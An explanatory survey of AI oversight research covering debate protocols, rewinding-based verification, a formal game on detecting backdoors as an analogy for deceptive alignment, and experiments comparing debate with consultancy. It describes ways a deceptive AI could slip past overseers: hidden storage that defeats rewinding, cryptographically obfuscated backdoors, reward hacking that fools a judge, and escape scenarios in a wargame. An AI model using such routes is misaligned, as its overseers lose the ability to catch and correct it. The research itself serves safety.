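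The PSPACE and NEXP results avoid this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class similar to NP in which the checker may use randomness. Under that limit, cross-examination loses the advantage over ordinary debate that it has in Hubinger's ranking.

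### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Researchers have since designed forms of debate in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument takes *T* steps to verify, the honest debater's work is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The method still works if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, because the honest debater can see any false step that is written down.

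This excludes conclusions that an AI can reach but can't justify in a complete argument of manageable length. When human answers are partly random, the protocol needs a further condition. If the probability of each human answer shifts by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion must shift by less than *K* points, for some fairly small number *K*. The number of judgements grows with *K*². Even for *K* = 1, the published protocol would take millions of samples of human opinion on the disputed step, so the number of judgements, though constant, is still too large to be practical.

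Prover-estimator debate doesn't require the whole argument to be written out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits the case for her answer into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. He doesn't have to say which one is false.
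3. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. She then splits that subclaim, and Bob estimates again.
4. Alice gains if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she named, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it isn't. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob can't find the factor, so he gives each of these 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. Alice could gain a lot by choosing the range that contains the factor, but she can't find it either. If she chooses any other range, Bob is wrong by only one percentage point. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because Bob wins when neither can locate the mistake.

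The main theorem proves soundness and completeness. Soundness means that for every strategy the prover, Alice, might use, there is an estimator who keeps her average payoff low unless she usually answers correctly. An honest prover can expect a payoff of almost 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the question, but one who is right half the time can expect at most about half of that. Completeness means that an honest prover can earn the full payoff against any estimator, however powerful, as long as she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable.

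An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of its conclusion only slightly. Suppose Alice's argument is correct but needs all of 100 subclaims to be true. If Bob gives each a 99% chance and treats them as independent, he can put the conclusion at only 37%, and Alice can't show that any single estimate is off by more than one percentage point. The same estimates would barely lower the probability of a conclusion that needs only a majority of the subclaims to be true. Honest provers therefore have to avoid unstable arguments, even correct ones.

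Stability isn't needed for soundness, so an unstable problem may make the protocol useless but shouldn't make it unsafe. However, if developers make an argument stable by taking a vote among many pieces of evidence, soundness does depend on those pieces being independent, which the protocol can't check.

Bob, the estimator, also needs more computation than Alice, the prover. If Alice makes *q* subclaims at a time, Bob's circuit has to grow in proportion to *q* × 2²𐞥, so each additional subclaim more than quadruples its size. Halving the payoff Alice can gain by deception also quadruples it. The proof constructs Bob by correcting his estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because it requires the true answers, but it proves that a good enough estimator of limited size exists. Training would still have to find that estimator, which is a milder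 form of the objection to Hubinger's optimal models.

| | Original debate | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater | unlimited | polynomial time | an estimator with somewhat more computation than the prover |
| Dishonest debater | unlimited | unlimited | a prover with somewhat less computation than the estimator |
| Problems covered | PSPACE | those with a complete argument that people could check in polynomial time | those where either answer, if correct, has a checkable argument that splits into subclaims |
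| What honesty costs | possibly exponential computation | writing out the complete argument | being able to answer every subclaim (prover); extra computation (estimator) |
| Extra conditions | optimal play | a small *K* if human answers vary | stability, for an honest prover to win; soundness only on average over questions |

Original debate covers the widest range of problems, reaching PSPACE, because it gives the honest debater unlimited computing power. If honest debaters are limited to polynomial time, it covers roughly the same problems as doubly-efficient debate, which also gives them a strategy they can carry out.

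Neither of the newer protocols is clearly better. Doubly-efficient debate withstands a dishonest debater of any strength, while prover-estimator debate (2025) can examine arguments too long to write out but needs an estimator that can match the prover. Irving explained in a forum comment that prover-estimator debate assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, as when both are copies of one model. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. This condition limits the gap between the two AIs but doesn't specify how capable they must be. A test with a weak estimator and a strong prover would fall outside the protocol's stated assumptions. It could be a fair criticism of how developers plan to use the protocol, but it wouldn't refute the theorem.

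### A guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a protocol that removes several of these limits. Bob wins immediately if he can show that Alice's argument depends too heavily on a few subclaims. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

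Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers meet them, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of choosing a false one. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one false claim could reverse the conclusion, and Bob would object that her argument is too sensitive.

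If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance at each level, and the debate has three levels, he exposes a false answer in at least one of every 64 debates on average. Running 200 debates would catch it about 96% of the time. Checking everything would mean examining 99³ claims, or almost a million.

Li and colleagues prove that this works for each question, not only on average, whatever strategy Alice uses. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false or to match Alice's computing power. The protocol nearly dominates prover-estimator debate in theory, because it handles the same class of problems.

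They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it can only ask people for judgements and can't examine how they reach them. This limit counts both the judgements the judge asks for and those an honest Bob consults. Bob could identify the false subclaims himself if he had the unlimited power assumed in original debate, but real debaters won't have it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't make the whole debate safe, since a debater can choose among winning arguments to pursue another aim.

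### Proofs and arguments

Computer scientists study how a weak verifier can check the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. An interactive proof protects the verifier from being convinced of a false claim even if the prover has unlimited computing power, while an interactive argument protects it only against provers limited to polynomial time, usually because cheating would require breaking some cryptography. ("Argument" here does not refer to the arguments that debaters make.) A theorem about an interactive argument therefore assumes a limit on the prover's capabilities, so comparing it with a theorem about an interactive proof means comparing protocols against different classes of adversary.

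The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any correct answer to a problem in PSPACE, and will almost always fail to convince it of a wrong one. Debate reaches the same class with two provers. The second prover matters because the single-prover result requires a precise mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgement. The single-prover result fails when the computation consults a black box, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper, but the debate result still holds. Theorems that hold whatever the black box contains are said to relativise. *The need to relativise in debate* (2025), a post by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that interactive proofs are relevant to AI safety only if they relativise.

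Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, quote that requirement and try to meet it with one prover. They object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of which has to be truthful. No single-prover method is efficient for every computation, because if the result depends on each of many unpredictable judgements, the verifier has to check them all. They therefore consider robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements is wrong. If a false result requires errors in more than 1% of the judgements, a verifier who checks 300 at random has less than a 5% chance of missing every error.

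The verifier must also make sure that the prover asked the right questions, and how much work this takes depends on the kind of guarantee. In Chen and colleagues' interactive proof, the verifier's work grows with the length of the computation, and the number of judgements grows with how many rounds of questions depend on earlier answers. In their interactive argument, both stay almost constant as the computation gets longer. The argument needs less work and fewer judgements because it only has to be secure against cheating provers that run in polynomial time, so this difference doesn't make it the better protocol.

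*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gets similar efficiency by limiting the prover's access to earlier questions, while leaving its computing power unlimited. An AI's overseers can save its state and restore it later, so they can ask one question, rewind the AI, and ask another. The AI doesn't know what they asked before, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first. In a test with a simple image classifier as the black box, the verifier consulted the classifier about 76 times to check computations that used it up to 67 million times.

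The guarantee fails if a cheating AI can store notes somewhere that the overseers don't rewind. But it doesn't depend on cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage because AI is leading to increasing scrutiny of the assumptions behind cryptography. An AI capable enough to need this kind of oversight might also be able to break the cryptography that an interactive argument relies on. Overseers who fully control the machine an AI runs on have reason to prefer rewinding. If they trust the cryptography but can't rule out hidden storage, they have reason to prefer the interactive argument. If they can rely on neither, they would need the more demanding interactive proof.

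## What can be proved about hidden triggers once both sides' powers are fixed?

Even a good oversight scheme could miss an AI that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. Backdoors pose a similar problem. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently only when an input contains a secret trigger. For example, a backdoored spam filter might work well but let through any message that includes a certain odd phrase.

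*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns the search for triggers into a game with exact rules. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center, whose earlier SmartVault game let the breaker fill in details of the AI as needed. In the new game, both sides know in advance what each can choose and see, so researchers can prove who wins.

### The rules

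The game uses functions that output 0 or 1 and come from a class that both sides know, such as all decision trees below a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function from the class and decides how likely each input is.
2. A referee draws the trigger at random from those inputs.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function from the same class. Its output on the trigger must differ from the original's, but the two functions may disagree on at most a small share of inputs, *ε*.
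4. The referee tosses a coin. The defender receives either the original function with a new random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger.
5. The defender says which of the two it is.

A defender who guesses blindly wins half the time. The defender sees the full description of the function and can test it on random inputs, but never sees the two functions side by side. The rules don't limit the attacker's computing power.

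Cryptographers have shown that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model alone would reveal, so the defender gets a particular input to judge. This setup is also realistic if a monitor can check each input while the model is in use.

The order of the moves matters. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, and each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one of them. The attacker first picks the function that outputs 1 on input 7, and the referee then draws 500 as the trigger. The attacker must now switch to a function that gives a different output on 500, and the only one in the class is the function that outputs 1 there. The defender can therefore call an input the trigger whenever the function outputs 1 on it. This fails only if the referee draws input 7, so the defender wins 1,023 games out of 1,024.

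Suppose the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the original function. The attacker can make the original function output 1 on the trigger, 500, and make the backdoored function output 1 on some other random input instead, such as 812. Whichever pair the referee hands over, the defender sees a function with a 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input. The backdoor has removed an unusual output at the trigger rather than added one, so the defender can do no better than guess. If the attacker could also choose the trigger, defence would generally be impossible for the same reason.

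### A defender with unlimited computing power

If the defender has unlimited compute, the result depends almost entirely on *ε* and the class's VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. In the example with 1,024 inputs, *d* is 1 because no function outputs 1 on more than one input. For neural networks, *d* is similar to the number of parameters.

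Christiano and colleagues prove that some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15*dε* against every attacker. They also prove that an attacker can limit any defender's probability of winning to the larger of 1 − (*d* − 1)*ε*/2 and one half. If *d* is 1,000 and the attacker may change one input in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of games. If the attacker may change one in a thousand, no defender does noticeably better than a coin toss.

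The winning defender tries to work out what the original function would have done. With *d* at 1,000 and *ε* at one in a million, the method goes like this:

1. Draw about 200,000 random inputs and record the function's output on each. There is at least an 80% chance that the sample contains none of the inputs the attacker changed.
2. Use these examples to predict the output on the input in question. The best known prediction method is wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average.
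3. Repeat with new samples many times and take a majority vote.
4. Call the input the trigger if the vote differs from the function's actual output.

This works because a function with such a small change is unusual for its class, and learning from samples tends to recover a more typical one. When *ε* is larger, the attacker can choose a set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, give them random labels and flip one. The flipped label looks as random as the others, so the defender can't tell which one was flipped.

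### A defender with limited time

The prediction method in step 2 takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask which classes a defender can protect in polynomial time if *ε* is small enough.

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use labelled examples to find a function that is probably approximately correct (PAC learning). Every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can replace the slow prediction method with the learning algorithm.

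The defender can win even when no efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions, at least in a model where programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues show this by constructing a class of random functions. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the original, and the defender wins by default. They acknowledge that the example is somewhat contrived.

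Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, each depending on the previous results, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests on the path to that leaf.

Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves and the attacker may change fewer than one input in a million. The defender flags an input as the trigger if it passes through ten or more different questions before reaching a leaf. A leaf that deep receives at most one input in 1,024, so even 100 of them would receive less than 10% of inputs. The defender therefore accepts an ordinary input to the original tree at least 90% of the time.

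A tree needs many questions to single out a few inputs, which makes the attacker's task difficult. If classifying the trigger takes *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the backdoored tree, at least one input in 2^(*a* + *b*) has the same answers as the trigger to all of them. The two trees disagree on every such input. To keep the disagreement below one in a million, *a* + *b* must be at least 20. The trigger is random, so there is at least a 90% chance that *a* is 9 or less. In that case *b* is at least 11, and the defender catches the backdoor.

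This defence takes no longer than running the decision tree once, which is much faster than learning the tree. It uses how the tree reaches its answer and doesn't test the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic.

They would like mechanistic defences for richer classes, but simple ones can fail. For logical formulas, one such defence flags any input that gives some part of the formula an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this defence. It differs from the original on only one input, yet each part of it receives every combination of values with probability at least one in eight on a random input. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, so a defender might succeed by simplifying formulas first.

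The result is different for circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender does meaningfully better than chance, even if the attacker changes the circuit's output on only one input. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that an efficient observer can't tell which of two programs with the same behaviour produced the scrambled version. Most cryptographers believe it is possible.

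| Class of functions | Unlimited defender | Polynomial-time defender |
|---|---|---|
| efficiently learnable classes | wins | wins |
| decision trees of polynomial size, all inputs equally likely | wins | wins, by running the tree once |
| circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | wins | unknown |
| all circuits of polynomial size | wins | hardly better than guessing |

(The table assumes that *ε* is small enough in each case.)

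In the last row, the two verdicts differ only because of the defender's computing power. With 100-bit inputs and circuits that a million bits can describe, the VC dimension is at most a million, and changing one input makes *ε* equal to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. By the formula above, an unlimited defender would lose less than once in 10²² games. The theorem about efficient defenders doesn't give a figure for a given input length, but an efficient defender's chance of winning falls towards one half as inputs get longer.

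Two researchers could therefore both be right if one reported that backdoors in circuits are almost always detectable and the other that they are undetectable. The second result would still hold if the attacker were also limited to polynomial time, because the attack in the proof already runs in polynomial time.

### Does the game describe a misaligned AI?

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI cooperates when it sees signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. The original function corresponds to a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function to a deceptive one, and the trigger to an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves.

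Deceptive alignment would arise from ordinary training, not from an attacker. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes the game as treating the training process as an adversary. An unconstrained adversary always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. This game constrains the adversary by making the trigger random, whereas a deceptive AI would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation.

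The result for unlimited defenders initially looks encouraging, because any deception that survives training should be rare enough for them to detect. If a model with a billion parameters misbehaved on much more than one training input in a billion, a training set of about a billion inputs would probably include some of those cases, and training would correct the behaviour.

But the defender's method probably wouldn't carry over to deceptive AI. It relies on random samples being unlikely to include the trigger, so that a model trained on them behaves like the original. Suppose an AI misbehaves whenever it concludes that its developers can no longer switch it off. New models trained on its ordinary behaviour might learn the same reasoning and misbehave in the same circumstances, so the vote would agree with the deceptive AI. Christiano and colleagues think their method may succeed only because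 the analogy is flawed in this way. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect when a model is reasoning about whether it is still in training and concludes that it isn't.

The negative result has the opposite weakness, because its attacker deliberately uses a cryptographic construction that Christiano and colleagues devised but consider unlikely to arise from training. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit, but one might still work for the networks that training produces. However, trained networks are already hard to understand, so they may be obfuscated in a looser sense.

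Developers also have information that the game withholds from the defender. The attacker's construction uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily spot the trigger. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the paper, Hilton (2024) suggested that researchers might benefit from examining the training data and watching the model as it trains. The defender's access to information could therefore matter as much as computing power.

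The Alignment Research Center proposed several other versions of the game. One gives the defender a record of the attacker's computation, as an analogy for watching training. Another lets the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. A third restricts the attacker's computing power. A result about one version doesn't automatically apply to another.

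### Later results with different powers

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives the defender less access and a different task. The defender can query the model but can't look inside it, and must produce a good answer without finding out whether the model has a backdoor. This is possible for some functions because the correct answer for one input can be computed from the answers for random other inputs. Suppose a model should multiply its input by 3 but has a backdoor at 10. The defender picks a random number, such as 7, and queries the model on 17 and 7. The answers are 51 and 21, and their difference, 30, is the correct answer for 10. If triggers are rare, neither query is likely to hit one.

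The paper gives efficient defences for data that a linear or polynomial function fits closely. These defences assume that someone has trained a well-behaved model before the attacker alters it slightly. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) studies how to train such a model efficiently, and describes provable guarantees for large modern systems as a long way off.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a training procedure installs a backdoor from those labels, it has learned the rule for recognising triggers from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Obfuscation doesn't help this attacker, because they can't choose the finished function.

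Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models recognised the rule in new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacked models memorised many of their training examples, but on new lists both sides did no better than chance.

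The defender in these tests received correctly labelled examples of triggers, which the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game never gets. Kaneko also tried getting labels with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked well for backdoors that needed up to eight phrases to appear together, though it often took more examples. At ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. Someone worried about deceptive alignment may have no examples until the AI first misbehaves.

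*Research Areas in Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists a question from the 2024 paper as a central challenge. The challenge is to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. A defence for such a class couldn't depend on relearning the function, the step that seems least likely to work on a deceptive AI. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

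The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now plans to monitor models during training. Giving his own view of the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer writes that if an adversary could obfuscate a model's weights, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to record each new fact or skill as the model learns it, so that its overseer has as much knowledge as the model. Winer says that mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's idea for spotting when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold while ARC studies why models perform well in the first place. He adds that nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

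## Can experiments compare oversight schemes at equal AI capability?

Experimenters can hold an AI's capabilities constant by using the same model in every scheme, even if nobody knows exactly what those capabilities are. They can't set the capabilities by definition, as the rules of the backdoor game do. They also need to hold constant the judge who supervises the model, the questions, the amount of computation, and the effort they put into getting good work from the model through prompts or training.

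These requirements can conflict. Debate uses two AIs where other schemes use one, so giving each AI the same computation gives debate twice as much in total.

### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared three ways for a judge to answer a question with two possible answers:

- In direct answering, the judge works alone.
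- In consultancy, a stronger AI argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The researchers assign it the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time.
- In debate, two copies of the stronger AI argue for opposite answers.

Gemini 1.5 Pro always played the consultant and the debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. The experiment covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million model calls.

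Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. The comparison with judges answering alone was less clear. When only the debaters could read the article a question was about, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though showing judges the article helped more. On text questions where everyone had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, while the weakest and strongest judges did better alone.

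These models are long out of date, but the study shows why using the same model isn't enough. A debate judge always hears both sides, whereas half the consultancy judges hear only the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes consultancy easy to beat. They also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen, which was right for 71% to 88% of questions across task types. In those cases, consultancy judges believed the AI about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Debate judges caught many more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

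Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight scheme. They imagine a scheme in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school maths questions, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The judge in their imagined scheme would therefore score over 90% without overseeing anything.

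They propose to measure how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. If a judge gives the AI's answer an 80% chance of being right when the AI is truthful and 60% when it is lying, the truth has an advantage of 20 percentage points. Under complete trust, the advantage is zero. They tried this on 100 school maths questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and three stronger models as agents, two of them both with and without a calculator. Their published scores are twice the advantage, so halving them gives:

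| Scheme | Advantage of the truth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 68 to 71 |
| The judge answers alone | 62 |
| The judge reads one argument | 61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 14 to 18 |

Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, which suggests that asking questions gave the AI more chances to mislead this judge. Debate did only slightly better than no help at all, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment a demonstration. The measure also relies on the assumption that models can imitate a deceptive AI reasonably well when told to. Because it is an average, they suggest that later work look at the worst cases.

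Judges' accuracy can depend a lot on how the AIs behave. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative to debate in which two AIs look together for the source of their disagreement and switch answers if persuaded. On 620 expert-level questions where exactly one of the two AIs had started with the right answer, judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method. With the same AIs and judges, average accuracy was 49.2% for ordinary debate and 57.0% for two independent arguments.

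The AIs were equally capable under both schemes, but the debaters had to keep defending their first answers while the collaborators were free to seek the truth. When the collaborators agreed, GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so a dishonest pair would only have to agree on a false answer to get it accepted. Jiang and colleagues assume generally reliable AIs and say that dishonest ones would make both schemes vulnerable. Their result is good evidence about how to help a weak judge use honest advisers, but it doesn't show which scheme would better withstand a misaligned AI.

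### A common skill scale

Using one model in every scheme shows how the schemes compare at one level of capability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what happens as the AI gets further ahead of its overseer. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A player rated 400 points above another should win 10 games out of 11.

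As a measure of general skill, they took each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Then they had the models play four games, with each model taking both roles:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, which follows Kenton and colleagues' version, the judge is the overseer.
- In Backdoor Code, an AI hides a flaw in a program and a monitor looks for it.
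- In Wargames, an AI in a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating these ratings to general skill, and used the lines to predict nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. For a final AI 400 points above the first overseer, they chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success:

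| Game | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Mafia means that all the steps in the chain would succeed together about one time in seven. Debate has a much higher success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while random players would almost never win the other games. A rough correction is to measure how far each result gets from chance towards a perfect score. Debate gets only about 3% of the way, the lowest of the games.

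Even with this correction, the percentages measure different things. In Backdoor Code, the AI also loses if it fails to write a working backdoor. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. In Wargames, the result depends on what the narrator finds plausible. A fair comparison of two oversight schemes would test both on the same task, such as finding flaws in the same programs.

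The 400-point gap is also an extrapolation, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. Engels and colleagues add that Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of intelligence and may partly reflect what people like.

The fitted lines are more informative within each game. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly more successful debaters, so oversight became easier as both sides became more capable. In Backdoor Code, the attackers improved faster than the monitors.

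### Uneven abilities

Two models with the same general rating may differ greatly in how well they lie, spot mistakes or follow a long argument. Experiments can address this by, for example, rating models separately for each role or measuring the particular ability that a scheme relies on.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did this for a form of debate in which one AI proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. Neither has to defend a view it thinks false. They compared this form of debate with consultancy, in which only the proposer makes its case. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and scored the judge by giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

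| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved by the stronger model alone | Solved by the judge alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
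| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

In each of the first two rows, the stronger model solves nearly 9 percentage points more problems than its judge. Debate helped only the first pair, although a researcher who matched the pairs by that gap would expect it to help both about equally.

A better predictor was whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones more reliably than a judge who saw only the solution. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic had almost no such advantage. The judges in those pairs also checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases under consultancy, but only 16% to 31% under debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both the critic's advantage and the judge's willingness to check before relying on debate. They present the pattern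 as a hypothesis, and they found it in the same five pairs it explains.

Judges can also differ in how well they use debates when the debaters stay the same. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and asked judges for an answer before and after each debate. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at 85% accuracy. After the debates, GPT-5.2 rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, though the fall may have been due to chance.

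People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debates, but fell from 51% to 49% in the consultancy group. This favours debate, but the debate group started with more wrong beliefs to correct, so the two changes aren't strictly comparable. Carro and colleagues used public benchmarks to establish that the debater was more capable than the AI judges, and concede that this is a limited measure.

### Abilities that a test misses

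A model may also be capable of more than it shows. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that, so an initial test would have ranked it as the weaker of the two, but it overtook the judge after a little training.

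The same starting model was trained in several ways. In the baseline, the judge rewarded solutions that it thought were correct. In debate, the model also played a critic, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. In a third version, rewards came from an answer key.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
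| Answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key gives a rough idea of how much ability training could bring out. Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between that level and the baseline. More importantly, accuracy in the baseline fell after its peak, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

The training conditions differed. Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solving problems. It also needed a word limit for the critic, which otherwise wrote more and more and won almost every time. Identical settings wouldn't necessarily have been fairer, since the best settings for one scheme may ruin another. A fair comparison should equalise the effort spent on finding good settings for each scheme.

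Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect the comparison. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge in their first pair a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. A team that refined its debate prompt but used the first consultancy prompt it thought of could have nearly doubled debate's apparent benefit.

Weak effort can also make a scheme look useless. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play the prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed. The questions were about long passages of text, and larger models checked the final subclaims. The estimator never reliably learned to give accurate probabilities, and the prover never reliably learned to expose the estimator's errors. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed its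 behaviour. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims were largely unrelated, and the estimator rated each about 50% likely to be true.

Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the failure is structural and not merely a result of using small models. They acknowledge that their models were small and their debates shallow, and that they never tested the obfuscated arguments the protocol is meant to prevent. Engels and colleagues' curves allow for a minimum level of skill below which a model can't play a game at all, and Guan and Hou's models may have been below it. The experiment also doesn't rank the protocol against others, because Guan and Hou report no accuracy figures for the two baselines they describe with matched computing budgets, direct answering and ordinary debate.

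For schemes meant to restrain a deceptive AI, the biggest worry is that the test model is bad at deceiving. Companies train their models to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues warned in 2024 that this may handicap a debater assigned the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Haiku out of Wargames because it often refused to play. As with the weak attacks on image classifiers, a scheme may then look safe because nobody got the model to cheat well. Engels and colleagues suggest training models to behave adversarially instead of only prompting them, though they couldn't do this with the many proprietary models in their study.

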